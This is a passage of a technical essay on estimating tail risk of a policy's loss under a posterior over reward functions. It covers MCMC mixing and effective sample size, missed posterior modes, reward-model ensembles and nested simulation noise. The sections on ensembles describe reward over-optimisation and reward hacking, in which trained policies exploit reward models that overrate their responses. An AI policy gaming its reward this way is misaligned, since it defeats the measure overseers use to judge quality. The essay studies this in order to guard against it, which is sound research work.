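$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Computing values from rewards requires planning, while computing rewards from values takes one subtraction per action. The sampler, ValueWalk, computes the likelihood from the values and the prior from the rewards, with a correction for the change of variables. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant reward functions that are still probable. Random steps give highly correlated draws when they are small and are mostly rejected when they are large.

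Variational methods are faster still because they fit a distribution of a chosen shape, often a normal, instead of running a chain. Bajgar and colleagues tested one such method, AVRIL, in a nine-square grid world. For some squares its distribution was about a quarter as wide as the sampled posterior, and it gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request. These errors are especially harmful when estimating CVaR, because it depends on the part of the posterior that a narrow approximation cuts off.

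### What a correlated draw is worth

The autocorrelation at lag $t$, written $\rho_t$, is the correlation between a quantity's values $t$ steps apart in the chain. For a quantity with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of N draws has variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \rho_t\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the autocorrelation time τ. It is 1 for independent draws, and the effective sample size is N/τ.

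A Markov chain has an autocorrelation time of about 500 if, for example, neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.996 that decays geometrically with lag. With that autocorrelation time, 100,000 draws are equivalent to about 200 independent draws, of which about two would lie in the worst 1%. This shortage can't be seen from the sorted losses, because the plug-in estimator still averages 1,000 of them.

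| At α = 0.99, 100,000 draws | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 5.61 | 10.52 |
| Standard error if draws were independent | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Standard error with τ = 500 | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Bias with τ = 500 | −0.25 | −0.62 |

The chain would need a million steps to match 2,000 independent draws. At the speed of Bayesian REX, that would take under an hour, so researchers who notice that a chain is mixing slowly can run it for long enough to compensate.

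For samplers that plan at every step, the time per effective draw matters more than the time per step. Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective draw in grid worlds of three sizes for PolicyWalk, a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals, and ValueWalk. In the largest world, one effective draw took PolicyWalk about four minutes and ValueWalk less than a second. At the measured speeds, 2,000 effective draws would take the following times.

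| Sampler | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 29 minutes | 5 hours | 5.7 days |
| PolicyWalk, Hamiltonian | 27 minutes | 2.3 hours | 10 hours |
| ValueWalk | 7 minutes | 24 minutes | 26 minutes |

ValueWalk slows down on harder problems. On three standard control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, runs of 5,000 to 10,000 recorded steps took 2 to 19 hours. These timings don't cover estimating the tail of a policy's loss, for which the effective sample size can be much smaller.

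### An effective sample size for the tail

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) warn in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the usual effective sample size applies only to estimating a mean. The same chain can be far less informative about a quantile. For VaR, the relevant effective sample size is that of the indicator that equals 1 when Z exceeds VaR and 0 otherwise.

Consider a chain that seldom enters the worst 1% of losses but stays there for 100 steps on average when it does. Apart from this, its losses are independent draws from the exponential test distribution. If the chain enters the tail with probability $p$ per step and leaves with probability $q$, the indicator's autocorrelation at lag $t$ is $(1 - p - q)^t$. Adding these up gives

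$$\tau = \frac{2 - p - q}{p + q}.$$

Here $q$ is 0.01 and $p$ is about 0.0001, so τ is 197. The loss itself has a much shorter autocorrelation time, because most of its variation comes from the other 99% of draws.

| Quantity | Autocorrelation time | Effective draws from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss Z | 43 | 2,300 |
| Indicator that Z exceeds VaR | 197 | 510 |
| Excess of Z over VaR, or 0 | 99 | 1,000 |

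The effective sample size for the mean loss suggests 23 independent draws in the tail, but the effective sample size for the indicator suggests only five. The chain visits the tail about ten times, but the visits vary so much in length that they give an estimate of VaR no more precise than five independent tail draws would.

The standard error of CVaR depends on the autocorrelation time of the excess, because the plug-in estimate is to first order an average of excesses. This time is 99 in the example because losses are independent within a visit. A chain that takes small steps would produce similar losses throughout a visit, and identical losses would raise the time to 198. The true standard error of CVaR is therefore between 0.44 and 0.63, compared with 0.29 from the effective sample size for the mean and 0.04 from the formula for independent draws.

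Vehtari and colleagues often find lower sampling efficiency for tail quantiles than for the mean or median. With Hamiltonian samplers, the effective sample size for the mean can exceed the number of draws, but this advantage rarely extends to the tails. In one test, they ran four chains of 1,000 draws each on 50 variables with Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails, and the lowest tail effective sample size was 34. Rewriting each variable as a ratio of two light-tailed ones removed the problem, which suggests that the choice of reward parameters can matter as much as the length of the chain.

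Standard software reports a tail effective sample size, which is the smaller of the effective sample sizes for the 5% and 95% quantiles. At α = 0.99, one should compute it for the 99% quantile instead. Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size above 400, but they chose that number to make the diagnostics themselves stable. At α = 0.99, only four of 400 effective draws fall in the tail.

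They also adjust an interval for VaR for correlation by replacing N with the indicator's effective sample size $S$. The endpoints are the sampled losses at the positions given by quantiles of a beta distribution with parameters $S\alpha + 1$ and $S(1-\alpha) + 1$. With 100,000 draws and an effective sample size of 200, the 95% upper bound moves from about the 950th largest loss to about the 410th. For the Pareto distribution, this typically raises the bound from 6.4 to 9.0. Even so, the method is optimistic with so few effective draws. Applied to 200 independent draws, it returns the largest loss, which is at or above the 0.99-VaR only 87% of the time.

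### Clusters of large losses

The extremal index θ describes how strongly large losses cluster. It lies between 0 and 1, and for a high threshold $z$

$$P(\text{largest of } N \text{ draws} \le z) \approx P(Z \le z)^{\theta N}.$$

The largest of N dependent draws thus behaves like the largest of θN independent ones, and clusters contain 1/θ draws on average. In the example above, θ is about 0.01 at the 99% level. For the sample maximum to bound the 0.99-VaR with 95% confidence, 299 independent draws are enough, whereas this chain needs about 30,000.

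Strictly, the extremal index is a limit as the threshold rises, and it can be zero. Roberts, Rosenthal and colleagues (2006), in *Extremal Indices, Geometric Ergodicity of Markov Chains, and MCMC*, find a close link between the index and whether a chain converges to its target exponentially fast. Jakubowski and Truszczyński (2018), in *Quenched phantom distribution functions for Markov chains*, note that when a sampler takes random steps through a heavy-tailed distribution, its maxima can grow unusually slowly, which is associated with an index of zero. Such a chain stays longer the further out it goes, so the most extreme losses come from the fewest separate visits.

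Normalized reward weights are bounded, which removes this cause of longer clusters. Clusters may still get longer over the range of losses that matters, so it is worth measuring their length at several thresholds, such as the 95%, 99% and 99.5% quantiles, before relying on extrapolation beyond the sample.

### Burn-in, thinning and published chains

The first draws of a chain reflect its arbitrary starting point, so researchers usually discard them as burn-in. Many also thin the chain, for example by keeping only every 20th draw. Thinning makes the remaining draws less correlated but adds no information. If the autocorrelation time is 500, keeping every 20th of 100,000 draws leaves 5,000 draws with an autocorrelation time of 25, which are still equivalent to 200 independent draws. Keeping every 500th leaves 200 draws, equivalent to only about 150 independent ones.

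Thinning makes sense when the loss takes a lot of computation. For regret, which requires solving a planning problem for each draw, keeping every 20th draw avoids 95% of those problems and loses almost no information. But the thinned draws may still be correlated, so formulas that assume independence need to be checked against the remaining autocorrelation.

| Chain | Steps | Burn-in | Thinning | Draws kept |
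|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR bound on regret, grid worlds (2017) | 10,000 | 100 | every 20th | 495 |
| Bayesian REX, workshop version (2019) | 100,000 | not reported | not reported | 100,000 |
| Risk-aware queries (2019) | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Bayesian REX, Atari (2020) | 200,000 | 5,000 | every 20th | 9,750 |
| Information-theoretic queries (2025) | 300 | 100 | about every 4th | 50 |

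The first row describes the chain used for Brown and Niekum's bound, which is computed from the sorted losses and assumes independent draws. With 495 draws, the 95% bound on the 0.99-VaR is the second largest loss, and its exact confidence is 96%. If the thinned draws still came in runs of five equal values, the second largest loss would equal the largest of 99 independent draws, and the confidence would be 63%.

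Brown and Niekum tested their bounds in simulation by counting how often the bound exceeded the regret under the true reward function. The bounds did well, but the test was lenient. If the posterior is accurate, a bound at the 97% quantile of regret exceeds the true regret in 97% of trials, even though it is below the 0.99-VaR it is meant to cover.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the same bound to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. The robot stops once the bound is below a chosen tolerance in every state. If correlated draws made the bound too low, the robot would stop too early, and readers cannot judge how likely that is unless the chain length is reported. The 50-draw chain was used to choose informative queries, so its length is not a flaw in that work. But at α = 0.99, a sample of 50 usually contains no draws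 from the tail.

There is little evidence on mixing (how quickly the chain moves through the posterior) for Bayesian REX. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) plot three of the 65 weights over time and judge that they appear to mix rapidly. The 2020 paper lists rapid mixing among the assumptions its safety bounds depend on.

A rough calculation gives some reason for doubt. In most of the 2020 experiments, each proposal adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each of 64 weights and rescales the vector to length 1, which turns it by about 2.3 degrees. If the posterior covered the whole sphere and the chain accepted every proposal, a single weight would have an autocorrelation time of about 2,500 steps. The 200,000 steps would then be equivalent to about 80 independent draws for estimating a policy's average return. A narrower posterior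 would shorten the autocorrelation time, and rejections would lengthen it. But the likelihood depends only on the feature totals of 12 demonstrations, so it leaves at least 52 of the 64 directions unconstrained. Reporting the effective sample size for each policy's return and tail indicator would settle the question.

### Modes that the chain never visits

An effective sample size reflects only the regions that a chain has visited. Suppose 2% of the posterior consists of reward hypotheses under which the policy's loss is 10, and the loss is 1 under all the others. The worst 1% lies entirely within the small group, so CVaR at 0.99 is 10. If improbable hypotheses separate the two groups, a chain that starts in the large one may never leave it. If it never does, every recorded loss is 1, so the estimated CVaR is 1 and its estimated standard error is zero.

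If the posterior density between the groups is $e^{-20}$ times its value within them, a chain taking small steps needs hundreds of millions of steps to cross from one group to another, though this estimate could be off by a large factor. A single chain that hasn't crossed shows no sign of the problem, because its first and second halves agree.

Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In Bajgar and colleagues' smallest grid world, the demonstrator walked to a goal square that ended the episode. The goal might have had a positive reward, or a mildly negative one if the demonstrator was escaping worse squares. ValueWalk's samples included both explanations. With more features and smaller steps, a sampler could easily stay with the first explanation it reached.

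The standard remedy is to start several chains from widely dispersed points and compare them using a statistic called $\widehat{R}$, which is roughly the standard deviation of all the chains' draws together divided by the typical standard deviation within one chain. Values well above 1 show that the chains disagree. Vehtari and colleagues advise using at least four chains and requiring an $\widehat{R}$ below 1.01. When chains are stuck in separate modes, their multi-chain effective sample size falls to about the number of modes found, however long the chains are. An effective sample size estimated from only one chain can be drastically too high.

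The older form of $\widehat{R}$ can miss differences between chains in the tails. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains with equal means, but gave one a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. The older statistic never detected the problem in 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version, which also compares the chains' distances from the overall median, did. For a safety assessment, one should compute the improved version on the loss Z as well as on the reward weights, and repeat it for each new policy.

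Dispersed starts help only if one of them leads to the missing mode. If a random start ends up in the 2% group with probability 2%, four chains have an 8% chance of finding it, and 149 chains are needed for a 95% chance. The odds improve if chains reach the group from a wider region, but the pooled draws then have the wrong proportions. If one chain in four settles there, the pooled sample gives the group a weight of 25% instead of 2%. At α = 0.9 the estimated CVaR would be 10, but the true value is 2.8. Starting a chain at a reward function that someone already suspects can likewise show that a harmful mode exists, but not how probable it is.

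Tempering can recover the proportions. It runs several chains at once on flattened versions of the posterior, proportional to $P(D \mid R)^b\,P(R)$, with $b$ ranging from 1 down to 0. At $b = 0$ the likelihood has no effect and the chain samples the prior, so low-likelihood regions no longer block its path. Chains at neighbouring levels regularly propose to exchange their reward functions. If their exponents are $b_1$ and $b_2$ and their current reward functions are $R_1$ and $R_2$, they accept with probability

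$$\min\left(1,\ \left[\frac{P(D \mid R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)}\right]^{b_1 - b_2}\right).$$

In this way, a reward function found by a flattened chain can pass to the chain at $b = 1$, which still samples the correct posterior.

Tempering takes little compute with Bayesian REX, but with PolicyWalk every extra level adds a planning problem per step, and more reward features generally require more levels. Tempering also fails when a mode is very narrow. If the mode occupies a millionth of the prior, a chain at $b = 0$ lands in it about once in a million steps. Intermediate levels help only if the likelihood rises gradually towards the mode.

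## Small ensembles of trained reward models

The samplers above work in small environments or on a few dozen weights attached to a fixed network. A reward model for a language assistant is a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, and running a Markov chain over all of them is impractical. Researchers instead train an ensemble of K networks, usually between three and ten, and compare their scores. The results for independent draws would apply with N = K if the networks were independent draws from the posterior, but they are rarely independent.

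### How an ensemble is made

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Engineers replace the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a "head" that outputs a single score for a prompt and a response. They then train the model on pairs of responses, one marked as better, so that the better response tends to score higher.

Ensemble members differ because some part of their training varies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains five members on the same data and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the head and the order of the training examples. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains each of its three members on examples drawn with replacement from one dataset (bootstrap resampling). *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the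 data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the data into separate parts and trains one member on each. These members are policies, but each implies a reward function that gives high ratings to the responses the policy has made more probable than the starting model did.

An ensemble of full copies of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, because every copy has to be stored and has to score every response while the policy trains. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) estimates that ten full copies of a two-billion-parameter model would need about 90 gigabytes. Instead, it attaches ten heads to one frozen network, which needs 9.34 gigabytes and leaves only 20,480 parameters to train. Low-rank adapters, which are small trainable adjustments to a frozen network, are a compromise between separate heads and full copies.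 *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) trains eight or ten of these at once.

These savings come from sharing parameters, so the members also share the common network's errors. Even members with separate parameters usually start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoided this shared starting point by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Few groups can afford to pretrain that many models.

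An ensemble can be large enough to train a good policy but far too small to estimate a tail. Coste and colleagues found that the quality of the trained policy improved noticeably from three members to four but usually little from four to five. That result doesn't mean that adding members is pointless when estimating a tail.

### Turning K scores into one

Let $r_k(x,y)$ be member $k$'s score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\bar r(x,y)$ be the mean of the K scores. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining them:

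$$\bar r, \qquad \min_k r_k, \qquad \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - \bar r)^2.$$

One member that greatly overrates a response can raise the mean. The minimum does not overrate the response as long as at least one member does not. The last formula subtracts a multiple λ of the variance, which lowers the score wherever members disagree.

The variance penalty also has a theoretical justification. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a distribution over rewards and deriving one effective reward from it, for example by guarding against less favourable distributions nearby. If the rewards are normally distributed and other distributions are penalised in proportion to their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of difference) from the original, the effective reward is the mean minus a multiple of the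 variance.

Taking the minimum across members requires their scores to be comparable, but preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Two members could match on all these differences and still score every response to one prompt 10 points apart, so the minimum would always come from the lower-scoring member. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and median meaningless, so they add a training term that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of compared responses towards zero.

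To estimate a tail, one should first compute a loss for the whole policy under each member. A convenient choice is the average shortfall relative to a reference policy,

$$Z_k = \text{average over prompts of } \big[r_k(x, y_{\text{reference}}) - r_k(x, y_{\text{policy}})\big],$$

in which the arbitrary offsets cancel. The ensemble's worst case is then the largest $Z_k$. Taking the minimum response by response gives a different number. If one member scores two responses 0 and 10 and another scores them 10 and 0, each member's average is 5 but the minimum averages 0. No member considers the policy that bad, so the result is not the policy's score under any reward hypothesis in the ensemble.

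### What the worst of K independent draws estimates

Suppose for now that the members are independent draws from the posterior and the loss is continuous. Each loss has a level, which is the share of the posterior with a smaller loss. The levels are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and K such points divide the interval into K + 1 gaps of equal average length. The expected level of the largest loss is therefore

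$$\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

If the members of an ensemble are independent draws from the posterior over reward functions, the worst of five falls on average at the 83rd percentile of misalignment. Its position varies widely, lying between the 55th and 99th percentiles in 90% of ensembles. The chance that an ensemble of $K$ members includes at least one from the worst share $q$ of the posterior is $1 - (1-q)^K$.

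| Members | Expected level of the worst loss | Chance of a member from the worst 5% | Chance of a member from the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 91% | 40% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 72% | 22% |

With five reward models, the plug-in estimate of CVaR at α = 0.8 is the largest of the five losses. This loss roughly estimates the average loss over the worst fifth of the posterior, but it is slightly low on average. It averages 2.28 for the exponential test distribution, where the true CVaR at 0.8 is 2.61, and 2.90 for the Pareto distribution, where the true value is 3.17. For both distributions, it exceeds the CVaR at 0.99 in fewer than 2% of ensembles. An ensemble would need 299 members for its largest loss to be a 95% upper bound on the 0.99-VaR, by the condition $\alpha^N \le \delta$ with α = 0.99 and δ = 0.05.

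One could try to estimate losses further into the tail by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean loss. For a normal distribution, CVaR at 0.99 is the mean plus 2.67 standard deviations. The standard deviation of five draws is uncertain by about a third, and the assumption of normality matters more. Even with the exact mean and standard deviation, the formula gives 3.7 for the exponential distribution and 5.6 for the Pareto, about two-thirds and half of the true values.

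### When members share their errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble's average is worth when its members' errors are correlated. If each error has variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the error of the mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

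Five members with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent members. Adding more members hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

This formula applies to averages, so the worst member needs a separate calculation. Suppose the posterior losses have been rescaled to a standard normal distribution, and that each member's loss is

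$$Z_k = \sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $S$ and the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent standard normals. The shared part $S$ might come from the pretrained network and is the same for every member. Each member on its own is still a perfect draw from the posterior. But the largest loss is $\sqrt{\rho}\,S$ plus $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the largest $\varepsilon_k$, so the ensemble searches over the individual parts and gets only one draw of the shared part.

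| | 5 independent | 5 at ρ = 0.8 | 25 at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number for an average | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected level of the worst loss | 83% | 65% | 74% |
| Chance of a member from the worst 5% | 23% | 12% | 20% |

Correlation degrades the worst member less than it degrades the average, but 25 correlated members still do worse than five independent ones. The result also depends on more than the correlation. If the five members were identical copies with probability 0.8 and independent otherwise, their correlation would still be 0.8, but the chance of including a member from the worst 5% would be 9% instead of 12%. Afrin and Shihab likewise caution that their covariance analysis certifies nothing about the tail.

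Shared errors can also bias every aggregate at once. If five members overrate a long but unhelpful answer by 2.3, 1.8, 2.1, 1.6 and 2.2 points, the mean overrates it by 2.0 and the minimum by 1.6. Because the errors are so similar, the variance is only 0.068, and a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts just 0.03 points.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every member. A score is the true quality plus an error, so adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average squared difference between a member and the ensemble mean is 0.16σ², while the mean's error has variance 0.84σ². Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgements. If the outside judge is noisy, its errors look exactly like errors shared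 by all the members.

Adding members to an ensemble does not remove a bias they share from a policy trained on the ensemble's mean. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as the ensemble grows, this policy converges to the best policy for the members' average reward function, which is the right policy if the members are unbiased.

### What ensembles do during training

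Most experiments with ensembles concern over-optimisation, in which a policy's score under its reward model keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. To measure quality cheaply, researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labels the training data for the smaller reward models and later scores the policy's responses.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with seven billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller models, mostly with 44 million parameters each. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They tested best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the policy, up to n = 12,500. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. There was no over-optimisation when they combined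 the ensemble's scores by taking the minimum or penalising variance, but there was when they took the mean and the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Without an ensemble, the penalty for moving away had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that the policy trained on the mean had been exploiting individual members that overrated its responses.

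Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preferences. Their 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. Models from the same pretraining run picked the same response more often and tended to overrate each other's top choices, so ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds beat ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat single models.

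None of these ensembles eliminated over-optimisation. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the ensemble's minimum score worked worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' results, and the studies differ in too many ways to tell why.

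The minimum did well again in Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, which compared an ensemble of three full reward models of 1.3 billion parameters with one of three heads on a shared network. Both ensembles reached a similar gold score, averaged over three seeds, but the heads needed one pass through the data instead of three. So members that share a network can be as useful for training as separate models. Ahmed and colleagues also compared predicted preference probabilities with actual results and found the minimum "technically miscalibrated", though they suggest that its pessimism usefully restrains the policy.

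In more recent work, Banerjee and colleagues found that their ten reward heads disagreed widely despite sharing a network. The median variance of the scores for a response was above 3 on all four test sets. The gap between the better and worse response's scores also varied considerably across heads, so the heads did not differ only by constant offsets. They then trained 80 small language models in the usual way and 80 with a method that discourages changes where the heads disagree. A separate reward model judged 29% of the first group to be worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% of the second, with no significant difference in average score. Because this comparison covers repeated training runs judged by one reward function, it does not show how one policy would fare across many reward hypotheses.

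Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, still saw over-optimisation with four-member ensembles, using either the minimum or a variance penalty. They attribute this to unfamiliar responses, which contain at least one token that would be unexpected in its position given the reward model's training data. A reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving familiar responses but only 58.10% of those involving unfamiliar ones, where chance is 50%. Unfamiliar responses became more common during training, and Dai and colleagues argue that all the members may overrate them at the same time. The ensembles were baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them carefully, but ensemble tuning doesn't affect the drop in a reward model's accuracy.

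Barla and colleagues are unusual in proving how many members make the minimum pessimistic. Their theorem covers problems small enough to list every prompt and response. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ensemble does not overstate the advantage of any response over the average response in the data, provided that the number of members is at least

$$\frac{7}{2}\ln\frac{(\text{prompts}) \times (\text{responses})^2}{\delta}.$$

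With ten prompts, ten responses and δ = 0.05, this requires 35 members. The logarithm arises because each member has a fixed chance of being pessimistic about a given comparison, so the chance that no member is pessimistic shrinks exponentially as members are added. The members train on separate data, so their errors are independent given the true rewards.

In experiments on language models, two or three ensemble members were enough to prevent over-optimisation. Three adapters on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model produced responses that an automatic judge preferred to the starting model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic methods. With two other models, using more than two members made the results worse because each member had less data to learn from. The best ensemble size was therefore far smaller than the number the theorem gives even for a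 toy problem.

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that making a policy more conservative while it trains on fixed data can lead to more reward hacking when it later learns from its own responses. The paper keeps the policy close to its starting point rather than taking an ensemble's minimum, but the result suggests that more pessimism is not always safer.

### Does an ensemble approximate a posterior?

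The case for treating ensemble members as posterior draws is that they behave somewhat like them, fitting the data about equally well and disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. Coste and colleagues cite evidence from other areas of machine learning that ensembles often represent uncertainty better than more elaborate Bayesian methods. Bootstrap resampling also has a theoretical basis, because in well-behaved statistical models with plenty of data, the estimates from resampled datasets spread out roughly as much as the posterior does.

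Cordero-Encinar and colleagues object that the members of an ordinary ensemble are not samples from a posterior, because their differences come from starting values, data order and optimisation noise. An ordinary training run searches for parameters that fit the data well, whereas a posterior sampler must also visit less probable parameters, in proportion to their posterior probability. They add that suitably coordinated training can make an ensemble approximate a posterior sample.

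The spread of an ensemble depends on how its members differ. If only the seed changes, the spread leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited sample of preferences. If the data is split into K separate parts, each member is trained on only 1/K of the evidence, which makes the spread too wide. In a simple statistical model, it is too wide by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$, or 2.2 for five members. This is a safer error than a spread that is too narrow, but the members still aren't a sample from the posterior given all the data.

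The training objective also affects how much ensemble members disagree. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained ten adapters on the same preference data with two settings, one of which rewards members for specializing in different examples. On prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful, specialization raised the variance in refusals between members from 0.054 to 0.118 for one model and roughly doubled it for two others. The variance barely changed on clearly harmful prompts. This makes disagreement useful for finding ambiguous cases. But because both settings used the same data, the amount of disagreement is not simply a measure of the uncertainty that the data leave.

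Ensembles have the most trouble with cases the data contain no information about. In the delivery example, no demonstration includes a flower bed, so no bootstrap sample does either. Each member's penalty for trampling then depends on its starting value and on any training term that keeps parameters small. If the penalty ends up near zero in all five members, the short route scores best under each one, and no member represents the hypothesis with a regret of 18. The posterior gives that hypothesis a probability of 3% because the prior does. An ensemble can include this kind of uncertainty only if someone builds it in, for example by deliberately varying the members' starting penalties and keeping training from erasing the differences.

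This evidence best supports the view that a trained ensemble is a sample from some distribution over reward functions, but generally not from the posterior. The ensemble's spread can help find inputs that deserve attention. The probabilities in the table for independent draws apply only if someone has shown that the members behave like posterior draws for the policy in question.

### Helping training and measuring the tail

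Using the minimum can improve a policy even if it misestimates the policy's worst-case loss. For example, subtracting 100 points from every aggregate score would raise the estimated loss by 100 points but leave the best policy unchanged, because the differences between responses' scores would stay the same. Training results therefore cannot show whether a minimum is at the 83rd percentile of the posterior, the 99th or somewhere else.

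Comparing scores with a gold model doesn't settle this either, because a gold model is a single reward function. Repeating the comparison with many gold models drawn from the prior would show how often a bound covers the truth. But this test would be as lenient as Brown and Niekum's, which a bound can pass while missing most of the tail.

Disagreement between members also predicts error imperfectly. According to Afrin and Shihab, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that using it to choose new training examples was no better than choosing at random. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving suspected the weak relationship arose because the members shared a pretrained model. Ahmed and colleagues suspect instead that the relationship depends on the task.

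Ensembles can be tested directly where a Markov chain can sample the posterior, as in Bayesian REX. One could train many ensembles of five heads on the same 64 features and the same preferences, compute the loss of a fixed policy under each head, and find the posterior percentile of each ensemble's worst loss. If the heads behave like independent posterior draws, these percentiles should average 83, with only 5% below 55. A much lower average would mean that the heads are too similar or too close to the centre of the posterior. The test would take little compute, since each head has only 64 weights, but it could not detect errors in the features, which the chain and the heads share.

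## Error in the loss computed for each reward function

The results so far treat each loss $Z_i$ as exact. But regret is the difference between two returns, and outside the smallest environments both are estimates. The fixed policy's return comes from a limited number of simulated runs, or rollouts. The best achievable return comes from a planner that may stop before it finds the best policy.

Estimating CVaR from such losses is a nested simulation problem. The outer step draws a reward function, and the inner step estimates the loss under it. Banks face the same problem when they simulate a future market state and then simulate again to price their portfolio in that state, so most of the theory comes from finance.

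### How noise inflates the tail

Suppose the estimated loss is $Z_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $Z_i$ is the true loss and the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero for every hypothesis. The errors cancel in the mean loss but not in the tail, because many of the highest estimates are moderate losses with large positive errors. If the true losses are normal with standard deviation 1 and the errors are normal with standard deviation 0.5, the estimates have standard deviation $\sqrt{1.25}$, or 1.118. CVaR at 0.99 rises from 2.67 to 2.98, and drawing more hypotheses moves the estimate toward 2.98, not the true 2.67.

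Zero-mean noise in the computed losses cannot lower the CVaR of the loss distribution. In the minimisation formula, $(z - t)_+$ is flat up to $t$ and then slopes upward, so noise in $z$ can raise its average but not reduce it. The noise therefore cannot lower the quantity being minimised at any $t$, so it cannot lower the minimum either. For VaR, the direction of the bias depends on the details of the problem, as *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) notes.

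Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, derive the size of the effect. With $n$ rollouts per hypothesis, it is approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 f(v)}{2n(1-\alpha)},$$

where $v$ is VaR, $f(v)$ is the density of the true loss there, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single rollout's error for hypotheses with losses near $v$. (Their final formula omits the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, although the step before it includes it.) Doubling the rollouts halves the bias.

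Noise inflates the tail average only through hypotheses whose losses are near the threshold $v$. Noise in losses well above $v$ raises the average as often as it lowers it, and noise in losses well below $v$ has no effect. The ratio $f(v)/(1-\alpha)$ measures how quickly the tail thins out, so noise of a given size inflates the average more when the tail is light than when it is heavy.

| Errors with standard deviation 0.5 | True CVaR at 0.99 | Increase from noise |
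|---|---|---|
| Normal losses | 2.67 | 0.31 |
| Exponential losses | 5.61 | 0.13 |
| Pareto losses | 10.52 | 0.05 |

In practice the noise may be larger in the tail. A reward function with a huge penalty for a rare event can produce both a large loss and returns that vary widely between rollouts.

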